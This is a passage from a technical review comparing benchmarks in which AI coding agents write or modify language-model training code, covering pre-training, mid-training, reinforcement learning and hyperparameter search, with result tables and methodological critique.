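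Only a little over half the attempts produced a valid answer file (the paper gives the average as 59.3% in one place and 55.1% in another). Agents beat the best published human result on four of the 20 problems, but only 1.58% of their results were that good. The average score was 24.1%, on a scale where 0% is the worst valid result and 100% is the best published one. The scale is logarithmic in the distance from a perfect score, so improving from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as improving from 99% to 99.9%.

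These figures are weak evidence about current agents, because the models tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. The more lasting finding is that the same model generally did much better when the harness let it revise its program than when it had a single attempt, so a test of first drafts alone would underestimate what an agent can build.

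### Competing with professional training software

PostTrainBench agents mostly leave the training loop to a library, so their scores are weak evidence that they could write the loop themselves. Singularity-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2026, tests this more directly. Three of its six tasks involve training: pre-training a language model from random weights, mid-training an existing model to prepare it for reinforcement learning, and using reinforcement learning to produce a coding agent. For each task, the agent has 12 hours on a machine with four Nvidia GB300 processors and no internet access, so it can't download a finished solution. Zhou and colleagues compared the results with published human recipes, which they ran in mature software on the same hardware.

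The agent builds more from scratch in some of these tasks than in others. For pre-training, it starts with nanoGPT, a compact training program by Karpathy. For mid-training, it gets Megatron-LM, a professional system for training large models. For reinforcement learning, it gets only a minimal framework and has to build most of the training system itself.

| Agent | Pre-training: perplexity (lower is better) | Mid-training: accuracy | Reinforcement learning: tasks solved |
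|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 12.77 | 0.319 | 0.533 |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 12.89 | 0.201 | 0.517 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 13.33 | 0.178 | 0.530 |
| Kimi K3, Claude Code | 13.60 | 0.051 | 0.422 |
| Kimi K3, Codex | 14.43 | 0.118 | 0.415 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 14.81 | 0.099 | 0.410 |
| GLM 5.3, Codex | 16.31 | 0.045 | 0.399 |
| MiniMax M3, Claude Code | 16.76 | 0.091 | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 17.58 | 0.155 | 0.442 |
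| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 20.67 | 0.134 | 0.437 |
| MiniMax M3, Codex | failed | 0.039 | 0.182 |
| Human recipe | 14.17 | 0.175 | 0.539 |
| Without the agent's training | – | 0.095 | 0.384 |

In 32 of the 33 attempts, the agent delivered a model that Zhou and colleagues could score, so getting a training program to run is no longer the main obstacle for agents of this generation. But many of the models were of little use. Four of the 11 mid-trained models did worse than the same base model without mid-training, and none of the eight agents running on open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) clearly improved the coding agent.

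The table has only one result per agent and task, so small differences mean little. The agents can also rank differently on other work. Opus 5.5 leads all three columns here, but it produced the worst model for school mathematics of any agent in the PostTrainBench table above.

The models that got better results cost more. Excluding the cost of the processors, model fees for the three tasks were $152 for Opus 5.5, $24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and less than $3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in either harness.

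### Pre-training a language model in 12 hours

The agent has about 8 million web documents and may choose any model size, architecture and optimizer. The score is the model's perplexity on 4,007 documents that the agent never sees:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, where a token is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 12.77 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12.77 equally likely tokens.

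The agents all chose the same broad type of architecture, and most of the difference between them came from how much computation they got out of the processors. In PyTorch's default mode, each operation runs as a separate small program, called a kernel, which usually writes its result to memory for the next kernel to read. A compiler can combine several operations into one kernel, which avoids much of this reading and writing. Agents had to adapt the compiler software to the GB300, a recent processor. The five runs that did this sustained 795 to 923 trillion operations per second on each processor, while the five that stayed in default mode sustained 307 to 513 trillion. The five best models were also the five trained with the most computation.

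The agents next had to divide that computation between model size and amount of training text, since a larger model gets through less text in a fixed time. Opus 5.5 measured the speed of its code before it settled on a size. It used about the same total computation as Opus 5, but its model had 30% fewer weights (not counting those that translate between tokens and numbers) and trained on 21.6 billion tokens instead of 16.6 billion.

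Opus 5.5 started its main run after 44 minutes and based its learning-rate schedule on elapsed time. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end so that the weights can settle, and they commonly do this according to the number of steps completed. If the machine is slower than expected, time can run out while the learning rate is still high. With Opus 5.5's schedule, the rate would reach zero before the deadline however fast the steps went.

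The human recipe came from OLMo 2, an open language model, and ran in Megatron-LM. It used about twice as much computation as Opus 5.5's run in the same 12 hours, so Megatron-LM was the faster software, but Opus 5.5 won by making better choices for a short run. It trained a smaller model, used the Muon optimizer instead of the more common AdamW, and took 1.4 times as many steps with half the batch size. It also lowered the learning rate over the last 40% of training, compared with only the last 1.3% in the human recipe.

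Experts who had 12 hours and the same assignment would probably have changed some of these settings too. Zhou and colleagues tried the recipe at two model sizes and kept the better one, but otherwise followed the published version. So Opus 5.5 beat a good recipe made for other conditions, which is a weaker result than beating a team of engineers at the same job.

### Mid-training for a later stage

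In the mid-training task, the agent takes Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with about a billion weights, and prepares it for a five-hour run of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method in the arithmetic example above. The reinforcement-learning stage is the same for everyone. The agent has about 700 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, worked reasoning and chat to choose from, far more than it can use in 12 hours. The final score is the average accuracy on three tests of mathematics, programming and science. The agent doesn't know which tests they are, so it has to build its own evaluations.

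Opus 5.5's model reached 0.319. The human baseline, a mixture of mathematics, code and science data called PRISM, reached 0.175. Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher than PRISM, but the differences were within the noise. A mixture with equal amounts from every dataset scored 0.117, and five of the 11 agents scored lower.

Opus 5.5 took 97% of its training text from worked reasoning. It kept only solutions with verified answers, left them uncut, and put them in the format the later stage would use. It trained the model on the responses but not the questions. When its own evaluations showed that the model it was training wrote complete programs where the graders expected a function, it added problems that called for functions. It also compared ways of lowering the learning rate and chose the one that led the model to finish its answers within the length limit more often.

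PRISM used a similar number of tokens, but more than half of them were ordinary web text and code. A model trained this way may know more but answer less reliably in the required format. Zhou and colleagues found that the submitted model largely determined the score, since the later stage mostly taught the format of answers. No model did better than chance on the science test, so the whole advantage came from mathematics and programming.

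Opus 5.5 therefore found a very good way to prepare a small model for this particular assessment. As with function calling in PostTrainBench, the human recipe had a broader purpose, and the scores don't show whether Opus 5.5's model would be a better starting point for anything else. Megatron-LM already contained the training system, so most of the agent's work was on data and experiments, though it did have to convert models between Megatron-LM's file format and the common one without a ready-made tool.

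### Reinforcement learning for a coding agent

The reinforcement-learning task requires the most new code. The agent has to improve GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion weights, at solving programming tasks in a terminal. It has 655 practice tasks, each with an automatic check of whether a solution works. The final score is the average success rate on two other groups of tasks. The first group is 73 similar tasks that the agent may use for validation but not for training. The second is 100 tasks that the agent never sees, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects. The rules prohibit fine-tuning on example solutions, so all the improvement must come from reinforcement learning.

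Here the model issues a command, reads the output, and may repeat this for a hundred steps before the check runs, whereas in the arithmetic example it wrote one answer and got one reward. Zhou and colleagues supplied the software that executes the commands, and the agent had to build the rest of the loop.

In the simplest design, all the processors generate attempts, then all of them update the model, and the cycle repeats. Coding attempts vary widely in length, so a basic version leaves many processors idle while the longest attempts finish. Opus 5.5 instead built an asynchronous version of GRPO, in which three processors generated attempts continuously and the fourth was free for training. The program sent updated weights to the generators in about 0.8 seconds.

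The drawback is that an attempt may come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. Standard policy-gradient methods assume that the model being updated produced the attempts, and they can push the weights in the wrong direction when this isn't true. Opus 5.5's program corrected for the mismatch with truncated importance weights, which in their usual form multiply each token's contribution to the update by

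$$\rho = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{generator}}(a)},\; c\right)$$

The numerator is the probability of token $a$ under the current model, and the denominator is its probability under the copy that generated it. If the current model is half as likely to produce the token, the token counts half as much. The cap $c$ prevents a few tokens with very large ratios from dominating the update. The correction also helps when the generating and training software compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights.

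All three leading agents corrected for this mismatch in some way, and all three made their weight updates large enough not to be lost to rounding. The weights were in BF16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Reinforcement learning usually makes very small changes, and a change that is too small rounds back to the old value, so the program can log hundreds of updates that have no effect. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also each chose to train only the 1.5 billion weights, out of 30 billion, that process every token.

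Opus 5.5 made 111 updates, then chose which checkpoint to submit based on six rounds of tests on 56 tasks it had held out from training. It had fixed the selection rule beforehand, which reduces the risk of picking a checkpoint that scored well by luck.

The human baseline was a published recipe for Miles, a professional system for reinforcement learning. It raised the success rate from 0.384 to 0.539. Opus 5.5's model reached 0.533, GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.530 and Opus 5's 0.517, and none of these results differed significantly from the Miles result in statistical tests. Opus 5.5's model and the Miles model each solved 18 tasks that the other did not. On the unseen SWE-bench tasks, Opus 5.5's model scored 45%, slightly above the Miles model's 42%.

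Seven of the eight open-weight agents gained between 0.008 and 0.058, which is within the noise, and the eighth made the model much worse. Several of the agents collected plenty of attempts but produced only a few effective updates from them.

Of the three training tasks, this one gives the best evidence that an agent can write a core training system, because the comparison is with software built for the same purpose and not only with a recipe. The comparison still favours the agents somewhat. Zhou and colleagues had to adapt the Miles recipe from a machine with eight processors of a different type to one with four GB300s, replace the software that runs the model's commands, and switch off a part of the training that the rules did not allow. The agents' programs also had to work only once, on one machine, for 12 hours, while a professional system has to work for many models on many machines.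 Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that building a frontier model takes far more time and computing power than their tasks allow.

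## Do agents do better with fixed scripts or with code they write themselves?

PostTrainBench measures what agents can do without starter code, but not whether they would have done better with a good script. Few experiments have compared the two approaches on the same task, and those few held different things fixed. In one, a mid-sized model got better results by rewriting a training program than by choosing its settings, but the best conventional tuning software scored better still. In another, agents did better with a fixed training library and a set of written procedures than with a bare command line. In a third, programs that agents had rewritten trained models several times faster than a well-tuned standard program.

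### Choosing settings or editing the code

In Karpathy's autoresearch project, a language model repeatedly edits the training program of a small model with about 50 million weights. Each new version trains for five minutes, and the best version so far becomes the starting point for the next edit. The agent starts with a working program, so this is level 3 on the scale above. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) points out that the agent can modify any of the code, so it can also change the search space.

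Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, used autoresearch to compare code editing with a search over fixed settings. They automatically extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training program, including the model's depth, two batch sizes and several learning rates, and set the allowed range for each by hand. Eight of their nine methods could only choose values for these 14, while the ninth, Karpathy's agent, could rewrite the whole training program. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one processor, enough for about 300 full trials, and ran each three times with different random seeds.

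The score is the trained model's bits per byte on validation text:

$$\text{bpb} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $B$ is the length of the text in bytes, and $p$ is the same probability as in the formula for perplexity. As with perplexity, lower is better. The original program scored about 0.991 and the best method averaged 0.974, so all the differences below are within about 2%.

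Two of the conventional methods need some explanation. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts past trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common each value is in the good group, $l(x)$, and in the rest, $g(x)$, and then tries values for which $l(x)/g(x)$ is high. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws its trials from a bell-shaped distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 C)$$

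In CMA-ES, the mean $\mu$ is the current best estimate of the settings, the step size $\sigma$ sets how far new trials vary from it, and the matrix $C$ records which settings should change together. After some results come in, CMA-ES shifts $\mu$ towards the settings that worked and adjusts $\sigma$ and $C$. Both methods use only the settings and the scores, and no information about language models.

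| Method | What it could change | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14 settings | 0.9908 ± 0.0002 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Any code | 0.9910 ± 0.0001 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
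| Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any code | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |

Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, hardly improved on the original program when it could only choose settings, but did clearly better when it could edit code. The gap of 0.0090 is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real, although there were only three runs of each kind.

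TPE reached 0.9768 with the same 14 settings, so the model could have done better with them, but it didn't search very far. The average distance between one trial and the next was about a seventh of TPE's, which also explains why the model almost never ran out of memory. Being able to edit code may have prompted the model to try bigger changes. The model also had more information when editing code, because that prompt included the full training program, while the prompt for choosing settings had only their names, ranges and past results.

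Opus 4.6 averaged 0.9770 by editing code, compared with 0.9768 for TPE. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code brings language models closer to the classical methods, but that even the strongest models they tested still fall short. The evidence doesn't show that Opus 4.6 falls short, because the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of its standard error, and three seeds are too few to separate results this close. Ferreira and colleagues also report no result for Opus 4.6 choosing settings on its own, so the study doesn't show how much a strong model gains from being able to edit code.

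In principle, letting an agent edit code can't make the best possible result worse, because the agent can still just change the 14 numbers. But it makes the search larger and gives the model more ways to break the program. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, failed in 87–94% of its code-editing trials, nearly always because of crashes unrelated to memory. When it could only change the 14 numbers, it did about as well as Qwen3.5-0.8B. The 27B model could edit code competently, but the conventional methods reached a similar score about four times as fast.

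Out-of-memory failures show how well a method learns from its earlier trials. Ferreira and colleagues also tested two versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model predicts how well settings will perform. These ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, even though at least one version had the earlier failures in its prompt. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that small and mid-sized models struggle to track a long series of results. *Remember, Don't Re-read* similarly criticizes autoresearch itself, arguing that its stateless design becomes inefficient over longer sequences of experiments. Stronger models had fewer out-of-memory failures (see the last rows of the table).

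Avoiding memory failures did not ensure a good score, though. The 27B model choosing settings had the lowest failure rate but one of the worst scores, while a conventional method called SMAC ran out of memory in 36% of trials and still reached 0.9778. These failures take less than 30 seconds each, so they use little of the 24 hours.

The agents in this study were also much more limited than Claude Code or Codex. They returned one complete program per turn and had no tools for running a short test, reading documentation or inspecting an error. The result therefore covers single edits to one small program, and an agent that can investigate before it edits might do better.

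### Combining an optimizer with a language model

Centaur, a hybrid that never edits the code, had the best average in Ferreira and colleagues' study. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, a language model is given the proposal, CMA-ES's mean $\mu$, step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$, the five best configurations and the last 20 results, and it may replace the proposal. The 27B model replaced it on all of those trials, and the 0.8B model on 95% of them. CMA-ES then learns from the result, whether or not the model replaced its proposal.

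In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and an attention pattern in which every layer covers all the preceding text. The language model changed the batch size to 64, switched every layer to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and raised one of the learning rates from 0.208 to 0.3. These settings produced a new best score for that run. Graphics processors tend to work more efficiently with batch sizes that are powers of two, but CMA-ES starts without that information.

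Centaur averaged 0.9763 with the 27B model, 0.9766 with the 0.8B model and 0.9739 with Opus 4.6. The first two are too close to TPE's 0.9768 to count as an improvement, so they give only weak support for the claim by Ferreira and colleagues that a 0.8B model is enough to beat every classical method. The result with Opus 4.6 is more convincing. Centaur beat Opus 4.6's own code editing by 0.0031, a little under twice the standard error.

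It is less clear how the language model helps. In one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the model chose the settings in 32% of trials but produced only 25% of the improvements, so its suggestions were no more likely than those of CMA-ES to set a new best. The results of the three runs varied less than those of CMA-ES alone, which suggests that the model mainly helped searches that would otherwise have gone badly. When they let the 27B model choose in 80% of trials, the average score worsened to 0.9902, close to that of the original program.

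On this task, a fixed training program with well-chosen settings did at least as well as any code an agent wrote. But each run lasted only five minutes, and Karpathy had already tuned the program, so new code had little room to improve the results.

### A fixed training library with written procedures

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed training system on PostTrainBench, with the same 28 assignments and scoring as above. The system requires the agent to train with LlamaFactory, an existing fine-tuning library, and supplies scripts to install and launch it. The instructions include the rule "Do not switch to another framework or a custom training loop." If training fails, the agent has to fix the data, the configuration or the computing environment and try again with the same library.

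The agent still has to find, clean and sometimes generate the training data, and may write code to do so. So AutoTrainess is close to level 2 for the training loop and to level 4 for the data. Yu and colleagues compared AutoTrainess with the same agents using only a command line, where the agents could write or choose any training code.

| Agent | Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Average |
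|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | Command line | 16.90 | 27.09 | 23.96 | 24.88 | 23.21 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | AutoTrainess | 25.67 | 32.60 | 25.60 | 23.88 | 26.94 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | Command line | 20.01 | 17.01 | 19.51 | 22.32 | 19.71 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | AutoTrainess | 22.08 | 25.91 | 24.20 | 21.20 | 23.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenCode | Command line | 8.14 | 15.18 | 14.77 | 10.43 | 12.13 |
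| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenCode | AutoTrainess | 16.72 | 21.76 | 15.82 | 24.01 | 19.58 |

AutoTrainess raised all three averages. Scores fell only for GPT-5.4 on Gemma, by about one point in each harness. In Codex, GPT-5.4's Gemma models got worse at school mathematics (from 53% to 41%) and health questions, but better at writing.

The scores on individual tests suggest that AutoTrainess mostly prevented failed runs and did less to improve good ones. On function calling, the four base models that GPT-5.4 trained in OpenCode with only a command line scored 98%, 0%, 0% and 97%, so the agent could train a model for this task but failed completely twice. With AutoTrainess, the four scores were between 90% and 95%. Function calling accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain in OpenCode. In Codex, about nine-tenths of the gain came from function calling, which rose from 74% to 96.75%, and from the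 science questions in GPQA, which rose from 22% to 29% (guessing gets 25%). Scores for writing short programs didn't improve, and GPT-5.4's models still solved almost none of the competition mathematics problems.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash started with more failed runs. With only a command line, all four of its function-calling scores and three of its four GPQA scores were identical to those of the untrained models, so those runs probably produced nothing usable. With AutoTrainess, one function-calling score rose to 70%, and only one GPQA score still matched the untrained model's.

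Yu and colleagues give one score for each combination, with no margin of error. Function-calling results vary greatly between runs, as Rank and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, so luck could explain some of the gain. But the average rose for both models and in both harnesses, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why the scripts can't take all the credit

Yu and colleagues then removed one part of AutoTrainess at a time and ran GPT-5.4 in Codex on Qwen3-4B. They also counted how often the agent's training and evaluation commands failed.

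| Version | Score | Failed training commands | Failed evaluation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoTrainess | 32.6 | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| Without the data procedures | 29.1 | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| Without the training interface | 20.2 | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| Without the evaluation procedures | 24.0 | 6.6% | 22.8% |
| Without planning and record-keeping | 24.1 | 3.2% | 19.6% |
| Command line only | 26.7 | – | – |

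Removing the training interface lowered the score most, but this is weaker evidence for fixed scripts than it seems. The losses from the four removals add up to 33 points, while the complete system gained only 5.9 points over the command line, so the losses can't be separate contributions. Three of the four incomplete versions did worse than no system at all, possibly because the general instructions require the agent to plan, prepare data, train, evaluate and record in that order. An agent that has to follow this sequence with a piece missing may do worse than one that is free to organise its own work.

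GPT-5.4's training commands failed about as often without the training interface as with it, so the failure rates also don't suggest that it needed the scripts to get training to run. Its evaluation commands failed more often without the interface, which Yu and colleagues attribute to confusion about where the finished model was and what form it was in. The agent also ran fewer experiments, going from training to evaluation 58 times instead of 111. A consistent convention for saving models might have fixed much of this without restricting the training code.

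Besides scripts, the training interface includes advice to make a short trial run first, to check that the prompt format matches the evaluation's, and not to treat a falling training loss as proof of success. Other parts of AutoTrainess require at least 32 test questions for any comparison between models and a structured log entry after every experiment. An experienced engineer could give all of this guidance to an agent that writes its own training loop.

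AutoTrainess also prohibits the agent from stopping before it reaches an explicit target, with the instruction "you must not stop for any reason". Agents on PostTrainBench often stop early, so this instruction alone might have raised the scores. To isolate the effect of the scripts, a researcher would have to keep the advice, the log and the stopping rule, and change only whether the agent may write its own training code.

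Fixed rules can also exclude useful methods. AutoTrainess prescribes full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. But Yu and colleagues credit part of a late improvement in one writing assignment to a switch to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The switch helped preserve the base model's writing quality.

### Rewriting a standard training program for speed

The strongest results for agent-written code come from a task with a different goal. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A-Train*, asked agents to make training faster without making the trained model worse:

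$$\min_{a,s}\; T(a,s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(a,s) \ge q$$

Here $a$ is the learning algorithm, $s$ is the software that runs it, $T$ is the training time, $Q$ is the quality of the trained model and $q$ is the required quality. Training time is the number of updates multiplied by the average time per update, so the agent can shorten it by making each update faster, by reaching the required quality in fewer updates, or by using slower updates if it then needs far fewer of them.

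The agent worked in Claude Code for about 20 hours. It began with a working program based on Hugging Face's standard training tools and could rewrite any part of it, so this is an ambitious level 3 task. Separate evaluation software set the main hyperparameters (the number of steps, the peak learning rate and the learning-rate schedule) and checked that the agent's program obeyed them. Chen and colleagues found that without this restriction, agents spent much of their time tuning these settings for easy gains. A-Train therefore reverses the usual division of labour, in which people write the program and the agent picks the settings.

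For the comparison, the evaluator also tuned the standard program's hyperparameters for each dataset. On new data, the standard program took 3,224 seconds to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B on a data-centre processor, and the agent's program took 229 seconds, a 14-fold speedup. A stronger baseline, PyTorch's torchtitan library, took 803 seconds. The main tests on three other combinations of model and hardware gave speedups of 11.6, 7.6 and 3.8 times over the standard program. On other data the speedups were often smaller, down to 2.1 times for long documents.

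Chen and colleagues also ran searches in which the agent could rewrite the software but not change the learning algorithm. Agents without this restriction produced programs that were 1.05 to 1.59 times as fast as those from the restricted searches on the data-centre processor, and 3.09 to 5.59 times as fast on a consumer graphics card. The consumer card has less memory but is fast at low-precision arithmetic, and an agent can make full use of that speed only if it may change the calculation itself.

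The programs that achieved these gains were less general. The one that the agent had written for Qwen crashed before the first training step on two models from another family, Granite. Chen and colleagues also ran searches for programs that would adapt to new hardware or new models, with mixed results. One of these programs ran out of memory on a graphics card with less memory than any used in the search. Another ran on a new type of Granite model at only 0.36 times the speed of the unmodified standard program. A safety check that the agent had written switched off one of the program's optimizations because it would have let information leak between training examples, so the trained model was fine but the program lost its speed advantage.

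The search itself also costs time. Chen and colleagues count the net saving as

$$G = \sum_{u}\left[T_{\text{ref}}(u) - T_\star(u)\right] - \sum_{k} T_k$$

where $T_{\text{ref}}(u)$ and $T_\star(u)$ are the times that the standard program and the agent's program take on a future run $u$, and $T_k$ is the processor time spent testing the agent's work in round $k$ of the search. For Qwen on the data-centre processor, the tests took 23 hours and the language model cost $102. The new program saves about 50 minutes per run on the code dataset, so it takes 28 such runs to recover the processor time alone. Anyone who needs to train a model once should use the standard script. A team that runs the same kind of job every day could benefit from code written for it.

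Earlier systems of this kind gave planning, coding and performance diagnosis to separate agents. Chen and colleagues found in repeated runs that stronger coding agents could coordinate these activities on their own, so A-Train gives one agent a goal and feedback and lets it decide what to do next. They published no comparison with a version that divides the roles, so their finding is an informed observation, not a measured result. It agrees with Brilliantov and colleagues' finding that GLM 5.2 did better in one long session than in a specialised harness. Both findings concern fixed workflows, however, and are not evidence against fixed scripts.

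Even A-Train kept some structure. Its harness saves the agent's unfinished code and a log that links each attempt to its result. In one case, after the evaluator rejected a rewrite of part of the model, the agent used both records to recover the code, correct the order of the samples and resubmit it successfully. Chen and colleagues expect stronger agents to need such records too, which suggests that the log was one of the more valuable parts of AutoTrainess.

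They also gave the agent a library of 15 tested code changes from earlier searches on Qwen to start from when working on a Granite model. In two searches with the library, the agent reached speedups of 3.56 and 3.72, compared with 3.39 in one search without it, and it took about half as many rounds to get most of its speedup. It adapted or combined the old changes instead of copying them. Three searches are too few to prove much, but this seems a promising compromise, because the agent gets tested code to build on and is free to change it.

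### Templates in The AI Scientist

The same trade-off came up in *The AI Scientist* (2024), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic collaborators, which describes one of the first systems to automate machine-learning research. The system generates research ideas, tests them and writes papers about the results. It starts with a template, a complete training program that people have written for a small, standard experiment. For each idea, a coding assistant edits the template and runs up to five experiments. If the program crashes, the assistant can retry that experiment up to four times.

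With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system completed experiments for 38 of 51 ideas using a template for models that generate points in simple two-dimensional shapes, 20 of 52 using one for language modelling, and 25 of 51 using one for studying how small models suddenly learn to generalise. That is 54% of all ideas, including a few that the system discarded as unoriginal before testing them. The much cheaper DeepSeek Coder completed 60%, but an automated reviewer gave its papers lower average scores than Sonnet's on all three templates.

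A working template also didn't guarantee correct edits. In one of the highlighted papers, the agent added a layer that was supposed to expand a two-number input to four numbers, but later code used only the first two of those four. The program ran and the results improved, though perhaps not for the reasons the paper gave.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) dropped the templates because they limited the system's autonomy and required people to draft a program for every new topic. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) covers both versions and describes how the newer one writes its first program from scratch, then improves it with a tree search similar to AIDE's. The system leaves the first stage as soon as it has a program that runs without errors.

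lovkush's blog post *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* quotes a note from the project's code repository, in which the developers write that version 1 has "high success rates" and version 2 "lower success rates". They add that version 2 doesn't necessarily write better papers, especially when a strong template is available. They recommend version 1 for tasks with clear objectives and a solid foundation, and version 2 for open-ended exploration. The quoted note has no figures.

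Version 2's best-known result can't fill that gap. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. But they had picked the most promising work at each stage, partly by whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, so one in three isn't the system's overall success rate. The two versions also used different language models and worked on different problems.

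In version 2, the agent no longer gets a finished experiment, but it still gets a good deal of human help, including some code. lovkush points out that the prompt for generating ideas specifies projects that can start "from the provided codebase". He adds that the repository contained generic training programs that seemed to serve this purpose, though he wasn't certain how the system used them. Yamada and colleagues' published coding prompt includes instructions on how to move data to the processor, when to create the optimizer and what to save, and another prompt has sample code for loading common datasets.

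### Do fixed scripts help weaker models more?

A weaker model makes more mistakes when it writes code, so it should benefit more from code that already works. Yu and colleagues tested this most directly in AutoTrainess, running two models of different strength in the same harness, OpenCode. The weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained 7.5 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 3.6.

But the pattern doesn't hold for every base model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained much more on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma, while GPT-5.4 gained more on Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Without Gemma, the average gains would be almost the same, at 5.4 and 5.2 points. Yu and colleagues also tried smaller models as agents, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and found that they performed poorly, but give no scores. So even good scripts and procedures may not help much if the agent is below some level of ability.

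The autoresearch experiments support the same conclusion. Qwen3.5-0.8B made practically no progress whether it chose settings or edited code, and it was useful only for occasional suggestions to CMA-ES. Most of Flash-Lite's edits crashed, so it clearly needed safeguards against errors in its own code. The 27B model did better with code than with settings, and Opus 4.6 did better at editing code than any smaller model. These results show that code editing requires a capable model, but not that a fixed program makes a weak model effective.

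The evidence fits a narrower version of the hypothesis, that fixed scripts and procedures reduce the number of runs that produce nothing, and that this helps weaker models more because they have more such runs. It is still unclear whether a fixed script holds the strongest models back. A-Train's speedups suggest that it can when new code could bring large gains, but Chen and colleagues compared their agents with a tuned standard program, not with the same agents restricted to running such a program.

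## Do agents change how a model learns, or only how the run is configured?

An agent with permission to rewrite a training program might do no more than lower the learning rate. That edits the source code but leaves the training method the same. The difference matters because a better method can help every later run that uses it, while a better setting mostly helps one kind of run.

A higher score doesn't show whether an agent changed how the model learns or only how the run was configured. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents 48 research papers with their code and data, and asked them to beat each published result. GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of six-hour runs with a standard harness, in 33.9% with one that searches a tree of solutions, and in 49.0% when the tree search had 12 hours. But any improvement on the number printed in the paper counted as a success, so a better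 learning rate, or even a lucky run, counted as much as a new loss function. Moukpe and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess novelty. In every configuration, five of the 48 tasks also contributed more than half of the total improvement.

### Settings and algorithms

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, tried to separate changes to hyperparameters from algorithmic changes. An algorithmic change rewrites the training algorithm itself, for example its loss, its supervision signal (the information the model learns from) or its update rule. A simplified training loop shows the difference:

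```
# original program
for batch in data:
    guess   = model(batch.question)
    loss    = error(guess, batch.answer)
    weights = weights - 0.001 * gradient(loss)

# hyperparameter: take smaller steps
    weights = weights - 0.0003 * gradient(loss)

# loss: also penalise drifting away from the original model
    loss = error(guess, batch.answer) + 0.1 * distance(model, original)

# supervision signal: learn from a stronger model's answers
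    loss = error(guess, teacher(batch.question))

# update rule: keep a running average of past gradients
    velocity = 0.9 * velocity + gradient(loss)
    weights  = weights - 0.001 * velocity
```

The definition does not cleanly separate algorithmic changes from configuration changes. If a program already contains the penalty with a weight of 0, changing the weight to 0.1 has the same effect as writing the new loss. Chi and colleagues count reweighting a term of the loss as an algorithmic change, so under their rules an edit to a single number can be either kind of change.

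### Ten repositories and a hidden evaluator

Chi and colleagues froze ten research repositories, each with a working training algorithm and a starting model. The agent gets four hours on one B300, a recent Nvidia processor, to improve the algorithm. It may rewrite anything except the evaluation, so this is level 3 on the scale above. It can test its ideas as often as it likes on a proxy measure that takes little compute, but it can't run the final evaluation.

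After four hours, Chi and colleagues take only the source code, without any weights or other files from the agent's experiments, and run it from the start in a fresh environment for up to 12 hours. A fixed evaluator then scores up to three of the latest checkpoints and keeps the best result. The baseline is the repository's original code, run and scored the same way.

The ten metrics have different units, so Chi and colleagues converted them to a common scale:

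$$\sigma(x)=\begin{cases}0.1\,\dfrac{\varphi(x)-\varphi_\perp}{\varphi_b-\varphi_\perp}, & \varphi(x)\le\varphi_b\\[2ex] 0.1+0.9\,\dfrac{\varphi(x)-\varphi_b}{\varphi^*-\varphi_b}, & \varphi(x)>\varphi_b\end{cases}$$

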